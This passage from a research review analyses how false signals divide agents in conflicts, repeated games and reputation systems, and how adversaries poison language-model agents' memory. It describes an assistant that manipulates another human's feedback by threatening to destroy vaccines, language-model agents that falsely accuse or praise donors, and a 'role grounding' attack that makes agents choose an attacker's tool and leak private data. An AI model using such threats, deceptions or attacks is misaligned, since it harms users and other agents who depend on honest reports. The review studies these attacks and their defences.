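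An aggressor can also divide its opponents through their beliefs about the aggressor itself. In *First They Came for the Others* (2026), Che, Huang and Lim study an attacker that may want to conquer one victim or two. It attacks the more valuable one first, and the other, the bystander, decides whether to join the defence. If the bystander knew it was next, it would join, and the first victim would fight. If the bystander stays out, the first victim surrenders, because that is better than fighting alone.

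In their main example, fighting together costs each victim 60 percent of what being conquered would cost. The bystander therefore joins only if it believes that the chance of being attacked next is above 60 percent. The attacker's benefits from the two conquests are the larger and the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and each attack costs it *k*. If the attacker expects surrender, it attacks the first victim whenever the larger number exceeds *k*, and the bystander's danger after seeing that attack is

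(1 − k) / (1 + k)

When attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1, the danger is 82 percent and the bystander joins. When the reduction is 0.5, the danger falls to 33 percent and the bystander stays out. The larger loss makes the attack look less like the start of a campaign, because the attacker must have had a strong reason to choose that particular victim.

A higher cost can therefore make attacks more common. When the cost is between 0.2 and 0.25, the prospect of a joint defence deters every attacker. Just above 0.25, the bystander can believe that it is probably safe. The chance of an attack then jumps from 0 to 94 percent, and the bystander's chance of being attacked rises from 0 to 56 percent. This jump depends on how the victims coordinate. For these figures, Che and colleagues assume that the victims settle on the outcome the attacker prefers, but above 0.25 there is also an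 equilibrium in which the victims keep resisting together and no one attacks. Che and colleagues also analyse a mixed case in which the victims sometimes resist together, and the chance of an attack still jumps at 0.25.

Like B in the provocation game, this bystander is right on average about how often a first attack leads to a second. It stays out because joining would be worse for it than the risk of being attacked next. The attacker's rhetoric doesn't change this in the main version of the model, where Che and colleagues assume that the attacker's signals are truthful. An attacker that dwells on a border dispute with the first victim therefore reveals how much the dispute matters to it. Such a signal can still divide the victims if it shows that the attacker has a much stronger reason to want the first victim than the second.

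The bystander may falsely believe that its neutrality will earn the attacker's goodwill. Che and colleagues call this *magical thinking*, because staying out does not reduce what the attacker would gain from a second conquest. They suggest that an attacker can encourage the belief by implying that it will remember or reward neutrality. The attacker is then sending a false friendly signal about itself.

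In the same example, suppose an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2. After a first attack, the true chance that the attacker would turn on the bystander next is 67 percent, so the bystander would join the defence, and no attacker would make a first attack. Now suppose the bystander wrongly believes that staying neutral adds 0.1 to the benefit the attacker would need before turning on it. It then estimates the chance at 51 percent and stays out. The first victim surrenders, and the chance of a first attack rises from 0 to 96 percent. In two thirds of those cases, the attacker then turns on the bystander.

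## How much harm do false reports do when agents meet again or rely on reputation?

In a one-round game, a false signal can spoil only one choice. If the same two agents meet repeatedly, the victim's hostile response gives the subject a real grievance, and the damage can continue after the adversary stops sending false signals. Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice often rely on reputation, so one false report can reach everyone who might have helped the subject.

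### Retaliation after a false report

Suppose two companies' agents lend each other computing time every night. Each night is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both agents play *tit-for-tat*, which means they cooperate on the first night and then copy their partner's last move. Without interference, they always cooperate and each earn 3 a night.

The agents learn about each other's moves from a log, and an adversary can alter the entries that the victim reads.

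| Night | Victim | Subject | Entry the victim reads about the subject | Payoffs (victim, subject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defected (false) | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperated | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Defected | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Defected (false) | 5, 0 |
| 5 onwards | Defects | Defects | Defected | 1, 1 |

If the adversary stops after the first false entry, the agents take turns defecting and each averages 2.5. A second false entry leaves both at 1 permanently, because the adversary sends it on a night when the victim defects and the subject cooperates. On night 3 the subject defects, so reporting a defection would change nothing, and falsely reporting cooperation would end the defections.

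Random errors do less damage than errors timed by an adversary, because some random errors restore cooperation. If every entry has the same small chance of being wrong, a tit-for-tat pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves in the long run, and each agent's average payoff is 2.25. An adversary that chooses when the errors occur needs two of them to lower that average to 1.

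The attack requires the victim to rely on the log. An agent that cooperated and can see that it earned 3 knows its partner cooperated too, so the attack works only when payoffs arrive late or are hard to measure.

### How much to forgive

Game theorists designed more forgiving strategies to cope with accidental errors. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, *tit-for-two-tats* defects only after two defections in a row, while *generous tit-for-tat* sometimes cooperates even after a defection. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that forgiving at random has an advantage because a partner can exploit an agent that always overlooks a single defection by defecting every other round.

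Let *g* be the probability that a generous agent forgives a defection. A partner that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and earns 0 instead of 3. Defecting once is therefore not worthwhile as long as

3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2

or g ≤ 1/3. A partner that always defects earns 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, which exceeds 3 only when *g* is above 1/2. So 1/3 is the most an agent can forgive with these payoffs without rewarding defection.

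At that rate, two generous agents recover quickly from a single false report. The victim retaliates with probability 2/3, the subject retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on, which makes two retaliations on average. Each one lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5, so the pair loses an average of 2 points. After the same report, a tit-for-tat pair loses a point every night.

An adversary that can alter the log every night does more damage. The victim then reads every night that the subject defected, and itself defects on two thirds of nights. The subject, who sees the victim's real moves, defects on four ninths of nights. The victim averages 2.70 and the subject 1.59. Generosity still helps, since a tit-for-tat pair would end up with 1 each, but most of the remaining loss falls on the subject.

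The subject may also stop cooperating. If the victim will read "defected" whatever the subject does, the subject can earn 2.33 a night by always defecting, and the victim's average falls to 0.67. Forgiving more often would not solve this. If the victim raised *g* to 1/2, a partner that defected every other night would average 3.25 under an accurate log, more than it could earn by cooperating.

*Contrite tit-for-tat* deals with an agent's own mistakes. An agent that defects without cause loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. Until then it accepts retaliation without defecting in return, so an accidental defection leads to only one round of retaliation. But a subject that has been loyal all along has no defection to make up for. The victim thinks its retaliation is justified, the subject thinks it is unprovoked, and they take turns defecting like an ordinary tit-for-tat pair.

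*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* points out that contrition needs public information about standing. If both agents read the same false entry, a contrite subject accepts one night's punishment and cooperation resumes. But the shared log also lets anyone who can write to it every night make the subject cooperate for 0 while its partner collects 5, and the partner would have the strongest motive to do so.

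### What tournaments with random errors leave out

The evidence for forgiving strategies comes mostly from computer tournaments. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes how Wu and Axelrod tested several of these strategies against the 63 entries to an earlier tournament, with a 1 percent error rate. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both performed strongly.

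With more errors and different competing strategies, forgiveness mattered less. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the winner at a 5 percent error rate was DBS, a strategy designed to account for noise. A "spiteful" version of tit-for-tat, which defects forever once its opponent defects twice in a row, also placed well, with a median payoff of 2.383 per round, compared with 2.534 for a neural network trained in noisy games.

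At a 5 percent error rate, a given pair of consecutive moves has a 1 in 400 chance of both being wrong. An adversary could produce those two errors on the first two nights, and the spiteful agent would never cooperate with that partner again. Tournaments that include language models have also used random errors. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write strategies for 1,000-round matches, and in the noisy matches each chosen move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. A flipped move happens and changes both payoffs, whereas a false report changes only what the victim believes.

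Language-model agents may hold grudges without being programmed to. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Akata and colleagues in which such agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

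*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a more recent and less bleak result. Two agents each chose a quantity, and either could profit at the other's expense by choosing more. In round 6 the researchers raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, and the other retaliated by choosing 5. In the next round they lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the second returned to 3.75, the best level for the pair by the paper's profit formula. One conciliatory move was therefore enough to restore cooperation, but the innocent subject of a false report doesn't know that its partner is waiting for one.

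### When it pays never to forgive

Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues found in *The Life Game* (2011) that an agent did better if it never forgave. Players faced a new randomly generated game in each of 200 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 9. Some rounds resembled a stag hunt, others a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The players were 48 agents written by students in the United States and Israel, five standard strategies and the researchers' own agent.

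That agent starts by trusting everyone and sorts the games in which cooperation benefits both sides into four types, from safest to riskiest. When a partner defects in a game of type *i*, the agent lowers its trust to *i* − 1 and then cooperates only in games of that type or safer. Versions of the agent differed in how many cooperative moves a partner had to make to win back trust. The version that required one averaged 5.689 points a round, the version that required four averaged 5.757, and the version that never restored trust averaged 5.836 and won its tournament.

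The differences are small, between 1 and 3 percent. The tournament had no errors or false reports, so every defection was real, and student agents that defected early were very likely to defect again. By the end, the unforgiving agent had classified 74.8 percent of the student agents as completely uncooperative. Cheng and colleagues warn that the students were mostly young men and that their agents may have been a biased sample.

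The unforgiving agent would also be easy to attack. A false report that a partner defected in a prisoner's dilemma (a type 3 game) would lower its trust in that partner to 2, but it would still cooperate in the safer games. The same report about a stag hunt (type 1) would end all cooperation with that partner.

Whether to forgive depends on how likely a bad report is to be false. Suppose hostile partners always receive a bad report and 5 percent of cooperative partners receive one by mistake. If three quarters of partners are hostile, fewer than 2 percent of bad reports are false, and never forgiving makes sense. If only a tenth are hostile, 31 percent of bad reports are false. An agent that learned to be unforgiving among students' programs could therefore do badly in a friendlier population, even without an adversary.

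### Conflict that outlasts the people who started it

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, extend Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on misperception to groups whose members can send each other messages. In each period, an older member of one group plays a stag hunt with a younger member of the other. People live for two periods, and in old age they remember only whether the opponent they met when young seemed to attack. That memory is wrong with probability ε. Some groups always attack, while normal groups prefer peace if they feel safe.

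One misperception can start a conflict between two normal groups. A person who wrongly remembers an attack will attack when old, the young opponent will remember that attack correctly, and the conflict will pass to the next generation. It ends only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful move. If the error rate is ε, this takes 1/ε periods on average, or 20 periods at a 5 percent error rate and 100 at 1 percent. Better observation therefore makes conflicts rarer but longer, and if observation were otherwise perfect, one false alarm would start a conflict that never ended.

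Gyarmathy and Lukyanov let the older person pay to send a private reassurance. The message has to be costly, or hostile groups would send it too. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.5, and being attacked while peaceful is worth -1. If a person with an alarming memory sees a 40 percent chance that the other group is hostile, reassurance prevents conflict only when it costs between 0.2 and 0.6. At a cost of 0.3, a normal receiver responds peacefully 75 percent of the time. Below 0.2, the sender attacks even after sending the message, and above 0.6 nobody sends it. The paper also claims a benefit for messages that cost less than 0.2, but they prevent no conflicts, because the paper counts any period in which either side attacks as a conflict.

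Reassurance makes conflicts start less often but doesn't shorten them once they have begun. If messages sometimes leak, the same conditions can lead to permanent conflict between the groups after a failed peace offer becomes public, or to permanent peace after a successful one does. The model has no adversary, but it suggests that a forged public record of a failed peace offer could do longer-lasting harm than a private lie.

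### How a few bad reports ruin a good score

Agents with many possible partners can't test each one themselves, so they pool their reports. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) describes the main ways to abuse such a system. *Bad-mouthing* means sending a false hostile signal about an honest user by giving them negative feedback regardless of how they behave. *Ballot-stuffing* means sending a false friendly signal about oneself by inflating one's own score with fake feedback, through extra identities or with help from others.

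The *beta reputation system*, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, turns reports into an estimate of how likely an agent is to behave well:

score = (good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a newcomer with no reports a score of 1/2. An agent with 8 good reports and no bad ones scores 9/10. Suppose others cooperate with it only if its score is at least 2/3. Three false bad reports lower the score to 9/13, or 0.69, and a fourth lowers it to 9/14, or 0.64. The agent hasn't changed, but everyone who follows the rule now refuses to deal with it. It then has no chance to earn new good reports, so its score may stay below 2/3.

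The system could give less weight to reports from unknown raters. If each false report counts half, the adversary needs eight, because seven only bring the score to exactly 2/3. If each counts a tenth, it needs 36. A longer record also helps, since an agent with 80 good reports can absorb 39 false ones at full weight. But if new identities are free, the adversary can create more.

Repairing a bad reputation through ballot-stuffing takes more work. An agent with 8 bad reports and no good ones scores 1/10 and needs 17 false good reports to reach 2/3. If it rejoins under a new name instead, a trick known as *whitewashing*, it needs only one false good report.

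Real ratings contain patterns that look like these attacks. *FairJudge* (2017) presents a method for detecting unfair raters. Those it flagged on Amazon gave an average rating of −0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1, while fair users averaged 0.62. On OTC, a trading network, the account it judged least fair had given 3,500 ratings, all of +0.5 and nearly all 15 seconds apart, which suggests a script. The method can describe only the unfair raters it flags. Some of them also gave reliable ratings, apparently as camouflage, and an attacker who did this more carefully might not be flagged.

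### Why filters can remove the wrong people

One response is to discard raters who disagree with everyone else. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a filter by Whitby and colleagues that does this. Each rater's reports imply a range of plausible scores. If the overall score falls in the extreme tail of that range, the filter drops the rater, recalculates the score and repeats until it drops nobody else.

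An adversary can get around this. For example, suppose all 8 good reports come from one regular partner and the filter removes the most extreme 1 percent at each end.

| Source of the false bad reports | Score before filtering | Whom the filter removes | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater sends four | 0.64 | The false rater | 0.90 |
| Four identities send one each | 0.64 | Nobody | 0.64 |
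| Six identities send one each | 0.56 | The honest partner | 0.125 |

The filter can detect one slanderer who sends four reports, but not four identities that send one each, because a single report implies such a wide range of scores that the filter doesn't reject it. With six identities, the overall score falls so far that the filter treats the honest partner as the outlier. It then removes the only person who has ever dealt with the subject, which makes the attack much worse. *Safeguarding E-Commerce* identifies the same weakness in majority rules, which throw out the honest raters once most raters are dishonest.

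Community Notes, a newer system on the social network X, has a similar problem. Users write notes to correct or explain posts, and other users rate the notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examined the filter that is supposed to exclude unhelpful raters. The filter removed nearly all bad raters until their number or activity passed a threshold, and then it stopped working. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, even below that threshold. These raters judge notes rather than anyone's disposition, but a reputation system also needs a way to decide whom to believe.

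A system can charge for reports without being able to tell honest raters from dishonest ones. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) concludes that systems can't eliminate bad-mouthing or ballot-stuffing but can make them more expensive, for instance by accepting ratings only from people who have bought something. At $1 a report, the attack on the agent with 8 good reports would cost $4, or $8 if new raters count half. That might deter a vandal, but it is unlikely to deter a competitor who expects to win the agent's customers.

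### When a refusal looks like a betrayal

In *indirect reciprocity*, agents help those who have helped others. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, so each refusal lowers the pair's total by 4. Under the simplest norm, agents judge each other only by whether they help, so anyone who refuses looks bad. If an adversary falsely reports that Jack refused to help, Ann will refuse Jack. That makes Ann look bad, so Ben refuses Ann, and the damage spreads to agents the adversary never mentioned.

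More sophisticated norms also take the recipient's reputation into account, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is acceptable. This protects Ann if everyone has heard the same lie about Jack, but not if the adversary told only her, because everyone else will see her refuse someone they consider good. The adversary may therefore do more damage with a private rumour than with a public accusation, whereas the provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's game has to speak in public.

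*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They studied the "leading eight", a set of norms that can sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation. When agents' private observations differed, these norms became unstable under some conditions. They studied noisy and incomplete information, which an adversary could make worse by choosing who hears what. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also describes a 2007 laboratory experiment in which people acted on gossip even when it was noisy, so human players would probably not ignore an adversary's rumours.

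### Gossip among language models

Ren and colleagues tested reputation among 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents rated each other in words and numbers, chose whom to stay connected to, and gossiped about partners who had pleased or annoyed them. The table shows the percentage of cooperative outcomes over the last five rounds in three settings.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment |
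|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, so these agents could have ignored it and still cooperated nearly as often. The researchers removed reports that were presumably mostly true and added no false ones, so this result doesn't show how much harm false gossip would do. In their system, a listener who hears something bad about a former partner can cut the connection, so a false story could end a good partnership. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive, so an invented accusation might stand out.

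*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* comes closer to a test of the attack. In its main donation game, nine agents play 36 rounds, and no pair meets twice. A donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a public message about what the donor did. Agents running on the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 98 and 100 percent of the time, respectively, with these messages and never without them. These agents care only about their own payoffs and help because a good reputation brings future help, so they have a lot to lose if reputations become unreliable.

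The researchers then added two attackers who never helped, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most of the language models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, capable agents compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted false criticism. An agent that helped someone and then reads that it refused has direct evidence that the accuser is lying.

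This is both a false hostile signal and a false friendly one, which makes the test one of the most relevant available. But the researchers measured the gap between the ordinary agents' earnings and the attackers', and the ordinary agents could earn more than the attackers while still earning much less than they would have without the attack. The two attackers also refused to help anyone, which exposed them. A slanderer that helped others would be harder to detect. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes a more concentrated attack, *targeted suppression*, in which several language-model agents keep casting doubt on one group member whether or not that member is right. The attack is meant to make the group disregard what the target says, but the same tactic could be used to make the target look selfish.

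Some false reports in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* came from ordinary agents. In one game, an agent running on Qwen3 received help from a donor named Jack, then announced that Jack had defected and advised others not to cooperate with him. In another, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly thanked a donor who had given it nothing.

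## Can an assistant be made to serve the wrong person's preferences?

Jack, the falsely accused donor, is a stranger to most of the agents that judge him. An adversary can also give an agent false beliefs about its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. An assistant misled in this way works hard for something its principal doesn't want, whereas one that is wrong about a stranger may refuse to help them.

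An adversary can make an assistant serve the wrong person's preferences even when the principal can tell the assistant what they want. The adversary can frighten the principal into saying something else, or get the assistant to confuse the principal with another person.

### Threatening the user

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate the threat with a game about vaccines. There are two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant who share a reward:

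reward = θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of type 1 and type 2 vaccines, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the team's human favours type 1. The human knows θ, but the assistant has to infer it from what the humans say. Each human states which type they prefer, and then the assistants make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

One assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the other team's human asks for the type that the assistant's own human prefers. Suppose the assistant's human has a θ of 0.75, and so prefers type 1, while the other human has a θ of 0.25. Without a threat, the other human would ask for type 2 and get 90 vaccines worth 67.5 to them. Under the threat, honestly asking for type 2 leaves them with nothing, while asking for type 1 gets them 90 vaccines worth 22.5. They therefore ask for type 1, and their assistant learns to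 make it.

The threatening assistant is the adversary, the other assistant is the victim, and the victim's human is the subject. Unlike the driver in the earlier van example, who never heard the false warning about him, this subject knowingly sends the false signal. The victim can't correct its mistake by asking again, because the threat still applies.

### Assuming that people want similar things

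Ward and colleagues' remedy is to have assistants assume that the two humans' values of θ are close. The other human's honest answer then contains information about what the adversary's own human wants, so the adversary has a reason to leave that answer alone. In this game, the assumption works if the two values differ by less than 1/18.

That number follows from the payoffs. Fifty vaccines of each type are worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ), which is 50 whatever θ is. Ninety of type 1 are worth 90θ, which is less than 50 when θ is below 5/9. Ninety of type 2 are worth 90(1 − θ), which is less than 50 when θ is above 4/9. Anyone whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 therefore prefers 50 of each.

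If two people favour different types, one has a θ above 1/2 and the other has a θ below it. If their values also differ by less than 1/18, each is less than 1/18 from 1/2. Both therefore lie between 4/9 and 5/9, the range where 50 of each is the better choice.

An assistant that hears the two humans name different types can now work out that its own human is nearly indifferent, and that it should make 50 of each. If it had forced the other human to agree, it would have made 90 of one type. To a human with a θ of 0.53, that would be worth 47.7, compared with 50 for the even split, so Ward and colleagues conclude that the threat is no longer worthwhile.

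The margin is thin, since an honest answer never gains the adversary's team more than 5 points in this calculation. The conclusion also depends on how the two assistants' output combines, which the paper does not specify. If they make a single joint batch, the threat is never worthwhile. If each makes its own batch and both count, the conclusion holds only if the other assistant adopts the assumption too. Otherwise, it responds to an honest answer by making 90 of type 2, and the adversary's team gets 92.3 in total, compared with 95.4 from the threat.

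Ward and colleagues list several other ways in which the remedy can fail:

- The adversary has less to learn from the other human as it becomes surer of what its own human wants.
- Some manipulation may be informative in itself.
- Influencing the other human may simply be worth more than observing them.
- An adversary that wants information may interrogate the other human to extract as much of it as possible.
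- People may not in fact want similar things, and the misperception could then lead to failures of coordination.

They still think the assumption is realistic in general settings, and argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it because it gives their assistants more to learn from. But their paper contains only this worked example and no experiment.

In the same game, a wrong assumption can make an assistant serve its own human badly. Suppose its human has a θ of 0.9 and the other human has a θ of 0.1. If the assistant assumes their preferences are similar and hears them name different types, it concludes that both are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each. Its human values that outcome at 50, but would have valued 90 of type 1 at 81. This happens without any threat or lie, because the assistant treats the other human's choice as evidence of what its own human wants.

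### A stranger's preference in the user's file

Language-model assistants can make a cruder version of this mistake. Many have a *memory system*, software that condenses what the assistant reads and hears into short notes and retrieves the relevant ones later. A note such as "the user prefers aisle seats" saves the user from repeating the preference, but it does harm if the preference was someone else's.

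In the preprint *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) show how an attacker can make an assistant serve the wrong person's preferences. They call this a *role grounding* attack, where grounding means working out which person a word like "user" refers to. The attacker's agent publishes a post that quotes its own user expressing a preference. A second agent reads the post, and its memory system keeps the word "user" but loses track of whose user it was, so the saved note appears to describe the second agent's own user.

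The post correctly identifies its publisher and may contain no false statement. Like the selective reports about a driver who sometimes refuses to brake, it creates a false belief from true material, though it misattributes a preference rather than a disposition. Assistants are especially exposed to this because they are supposed to do what their users want, much like the complete altruist in the earlier gift example.

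### How often the attack worked

Bu and colleagues built a simulated social platform for AI agents, modelled on a real one called Moltbook. They combined five memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, Hindsight, MemOS and LangMem) with six language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. In each of the thirty combinations, the agent read posts, including the attacker's, and then handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and the weather. For each request, it had to choose an outside program, or *tool*, from a list that included one the attacker controlled. The researchers repeated this procedure 15 times.

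The attacker wanted to get its tool chosen and to make the agent pass private information to that tool. Getting the information required the memory system to record a second false preference that seemed to justify sharing it. The table compares this attack's average success rates with those of three earlier attacks.

| Attack | Method | Agent chose the attacker's tool | Agent also gave it private data |
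|---|---|---|---|
| MPMA | Attractive tool names and descriptions | 59.48% | 7.02% |
| Adversarial search | Exaggerated praise and criticism of rival tools | 74.04% | 8.25% |
| Hidden in Memory | Invented content posing as a trusted source | 68.95% | 47.63% |
| Role grounding | A quoted preference of somebody else's user | 92.37% | 69.57% |

The attack had a very large effect on tool choice. Without it, an agent choosing evenly among ten tools would pick the attacker's about 10 percent of the time. In a check with one model and no memory, no tool in any category received more than 32 percent of the choices.

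Role grounding's lead over the Hidden in Memory attack is smaller when A-MEM is excluded. Hidden in Memory succeeded only 20 percent of the time against A-MEM, but it averaged 81 percent across the other four memory systems, where role grounding averaged 92 percent.

The attack's success rate in steering tool choice depended mainly on the memory system, ranging from an average of 78 percent with Hindsight to 99 percent with Mem0. Leaks of private data depended more on the model. The two OpenAI models leaked the data in 43 percent of requests on average, and the other four leaked it in 83 percent.

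Advertising the attacker's tool with exaggerated praise led the OpenAI models to choose it 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for role grounding, but never got them to hand over private data. This fits the idea that an agent may try a tool because of an advertisement but shares its user's data only if it believes the user would want that. It is not a clean test, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

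When several attackers competed for the same requests, role grounding still won 78 percent of them on average. It did worst with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, winning between 41 and 64 percent, while advertising won most of the rest.

The leak rates vary between tests. MemOS with GPT-5.6 Luna, the other OpenAI model, leaked data in 18 percent of requests in the main test, but in 44 to 65 percent in a further test that asked separately for e-mail addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and access keys.

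The sample size is also in some doubt. All thirty average success rates for tool choice are exact multiples of 0.4 percent. Testing 250 requests per combination would produce this pattern, whereas 15 runs of 500 requests would normally give less regular averages. The effect is large enough to be credible even with a smaller sample, but small differences between memory systems or models may not mean much.

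### Where the error arises

Bu and colleagues followed 125 attack posts through three of the memory systems to find out where the agents went wrong. They sorted the notes containing the attacker's preference by the person it was attributed to, then checked what the agents did with the notes they retrieved.

| | Mem0 | A-MEM | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes that named the wrong person | 78% | 76% | 99% |
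| Stored notes that mentioned the attacker but still credited the victim's user | 4% | 16% | 0% |
| Stored notes that named the right person | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Attacker's tool chosen after a wrong note | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Attacker's tool chosen after a right note | none retrieved | 9% | 8% |

The figure in the last row is about what chance would produce with ten tools. Agents mostly ignored the preference when the note attributed it to a stranger, and nearly always followed it when the note attributed it to their user. The preference was worded much the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the misattribution causes the change in behaviour.

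Even when A-MEM's notes recorded that the attacker's agent had said something, agents chose the attacker's tool 90 percent of the time if the notes still credited the preference to the victim's user. Every post on the platform carried a label identifying its publisher, and this label stayed attached while the memory system stored and retrieved the material, so the systems had the information they needed to work out whose preference it was.

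To test whether the systems misread the post or understood it but wrote careless notes, the researchers had each system state, as it wrote each note, whether "user" meant its own user or somebody else. Mem0 chose its own user for 92.4 percent of the notes, and A-MEM and Hindsight did for all of them. The error therefore seems to occur when the system interprets the post.

Language models did much of the sorting behind these figures, and people resolved disagreements. When two people independently relabelled 200 items and a third settled their differences, the models' labels matched 90 percent of the final human labels. An error rate of about 10 percent matters for the small categories, but it can't explain the gap between 95 percent and 9 percent.

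Agents using A-MEM chose the attacker's tool in 94 percent of requests on average, even though more than a fifth of the notes they retrieved named the right person. One explanation is that agents can retrieve several notes for one request, and a single note naming the wrong person may be enough to make them choose the attacker's tool.

### A reminder about who is speaking

In an appendix, Bu and colleagues report testing one defence. Before each memory update, they reminded the memory system who its own user was, who had published the post, and that a "user" quoted in the post was someone else. They also asked it to record the owner of every preference, or to mark the owner as unknown.

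The reminder cut the attacker's average success in steering tool choice from 94 to 32 percent. Success fell to 6 percent with A-MEM and 12 percent with LangMem, about what chance would produce, but only to 32 percent with Hindsight, 55 percent with Mem0 and 57 percent with MemOS. These figures come from one run of 110 requests with a single model, and the researchers do not report whether the reminder also prevented leaks or whether an attacker could adapt to it. Labelling stored preferences by owner is a more general form of the same defence.

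### Do other researchers find the same weakness?

Nobody appears to have repeated the role-grounding experiment, but other researchers have examined how well memory systems keep track of people. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai et al., 2026) tested such systems, including three that Bu and colleagues attacked, on simulated workplace chats in which the right answer can depend on who is asking. Hindsight did best, answering 46 percent of questions correctly, while A-MEM scored 35 percent and Mem0 26 percent. A simple keyword search through the original messages scored 43 percent.

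Some questions used words like "my", so the system had to work out whom they referred to. Mem0 answered 20 percent of these correctly, Hindsight 41 percent and A-MEM 47 percent. A standard search by meaning, with no model of the individual users, also scored 47 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems lose information about speakers during storage, before it reaches the language model.

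The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a basic search-based agent had failed to answer. The test also doesn't measure how often a system gave one person's preference to another, so it supports the claim that these systems are poor at tracking speakers but can't confirm the rates of 76 to 99 percent. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which proposes a memory system for group chats, likewise warns that existing methods of condensing conversations may not preserve who said what.

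A memory system can confuse people who share a first name. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) gave a memory system 1,200 unfinished messages, 223 of which mentioned a first name that could refer to more than one person. In 145 of those, the system retrieved a fact about the wrong person, often alongside the right fact. Removing outdated facts didn't solve this, because the fact about the wrong person was usually still current.

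Memory systems can get simpler cases right. *HabitusMem* (2026) includes ten conversations in which the user mentions buying a birthday present for a sister, and all the resulting notes recorded that the item was a gift for her. A memory system may therefore record a plain statement about another person correctly and still fail to work out who is speaking inside a quotation.

### Does the name on a note control what the agent does?

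The best independent evidence on this point concerns passwords. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve many people and keep their logins in one shared memory in *Whose Credential Is It?*. There was no attacker. In the main test, the researchers replaced one of the current user's logins with another person's and changed only how the note described it.

When the note didn't name an owner, each of seven models used the other person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. In one run where the note ended with an owner's name, an agent ignored the name and bought earbuds with the other person's saved card. The purchase passed all the benchmark's checks for a successful task.

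Putting the owner's name in the sentence that contained the login cut misuse from 92 cases to 1 across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, two of the models again used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and in 32 and 30 with a different layout. Although these runs tested logins rather than preferences, the pattern matches Bu and colleagues' finding that agents mostly leave a stranger's information alone when it is labeled with its owner's name, and rely on it when it is labeled as their user's.

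Labeling preferences with the correct owner doesn't always stop an agent from applying them to the wrong person. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents shared a memory in which every preference carried its owner's name, and they were told not to copy other users' preferences into a final order. One agent still ordered a user's drink hot because someone else had once ordered it that way, and it described this as the user's own earlier preference.

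The mistaken preference can even come from the assistant. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined cases where an assistant suggests a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches, and the user moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user accepted the suggestion, and otherwise ask.

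Chen and colleagues gave credit only when an agent acted correctly in both versions of a story, one where the user had accepted a suggestion and one where the user had ignored it. Across four models and four memory systems, the best score was 23 percent. Giving agents the full conversation didn't help much, and they scored between 3 and 14 percent. When the researchers gave one agent more detail about the suggestions but not about the user's reaction, it carried out 53 percent of the ignored suggestions, up from 26 percent. A more detailed record of what was said can make this error more common if it omits who agreed to it.

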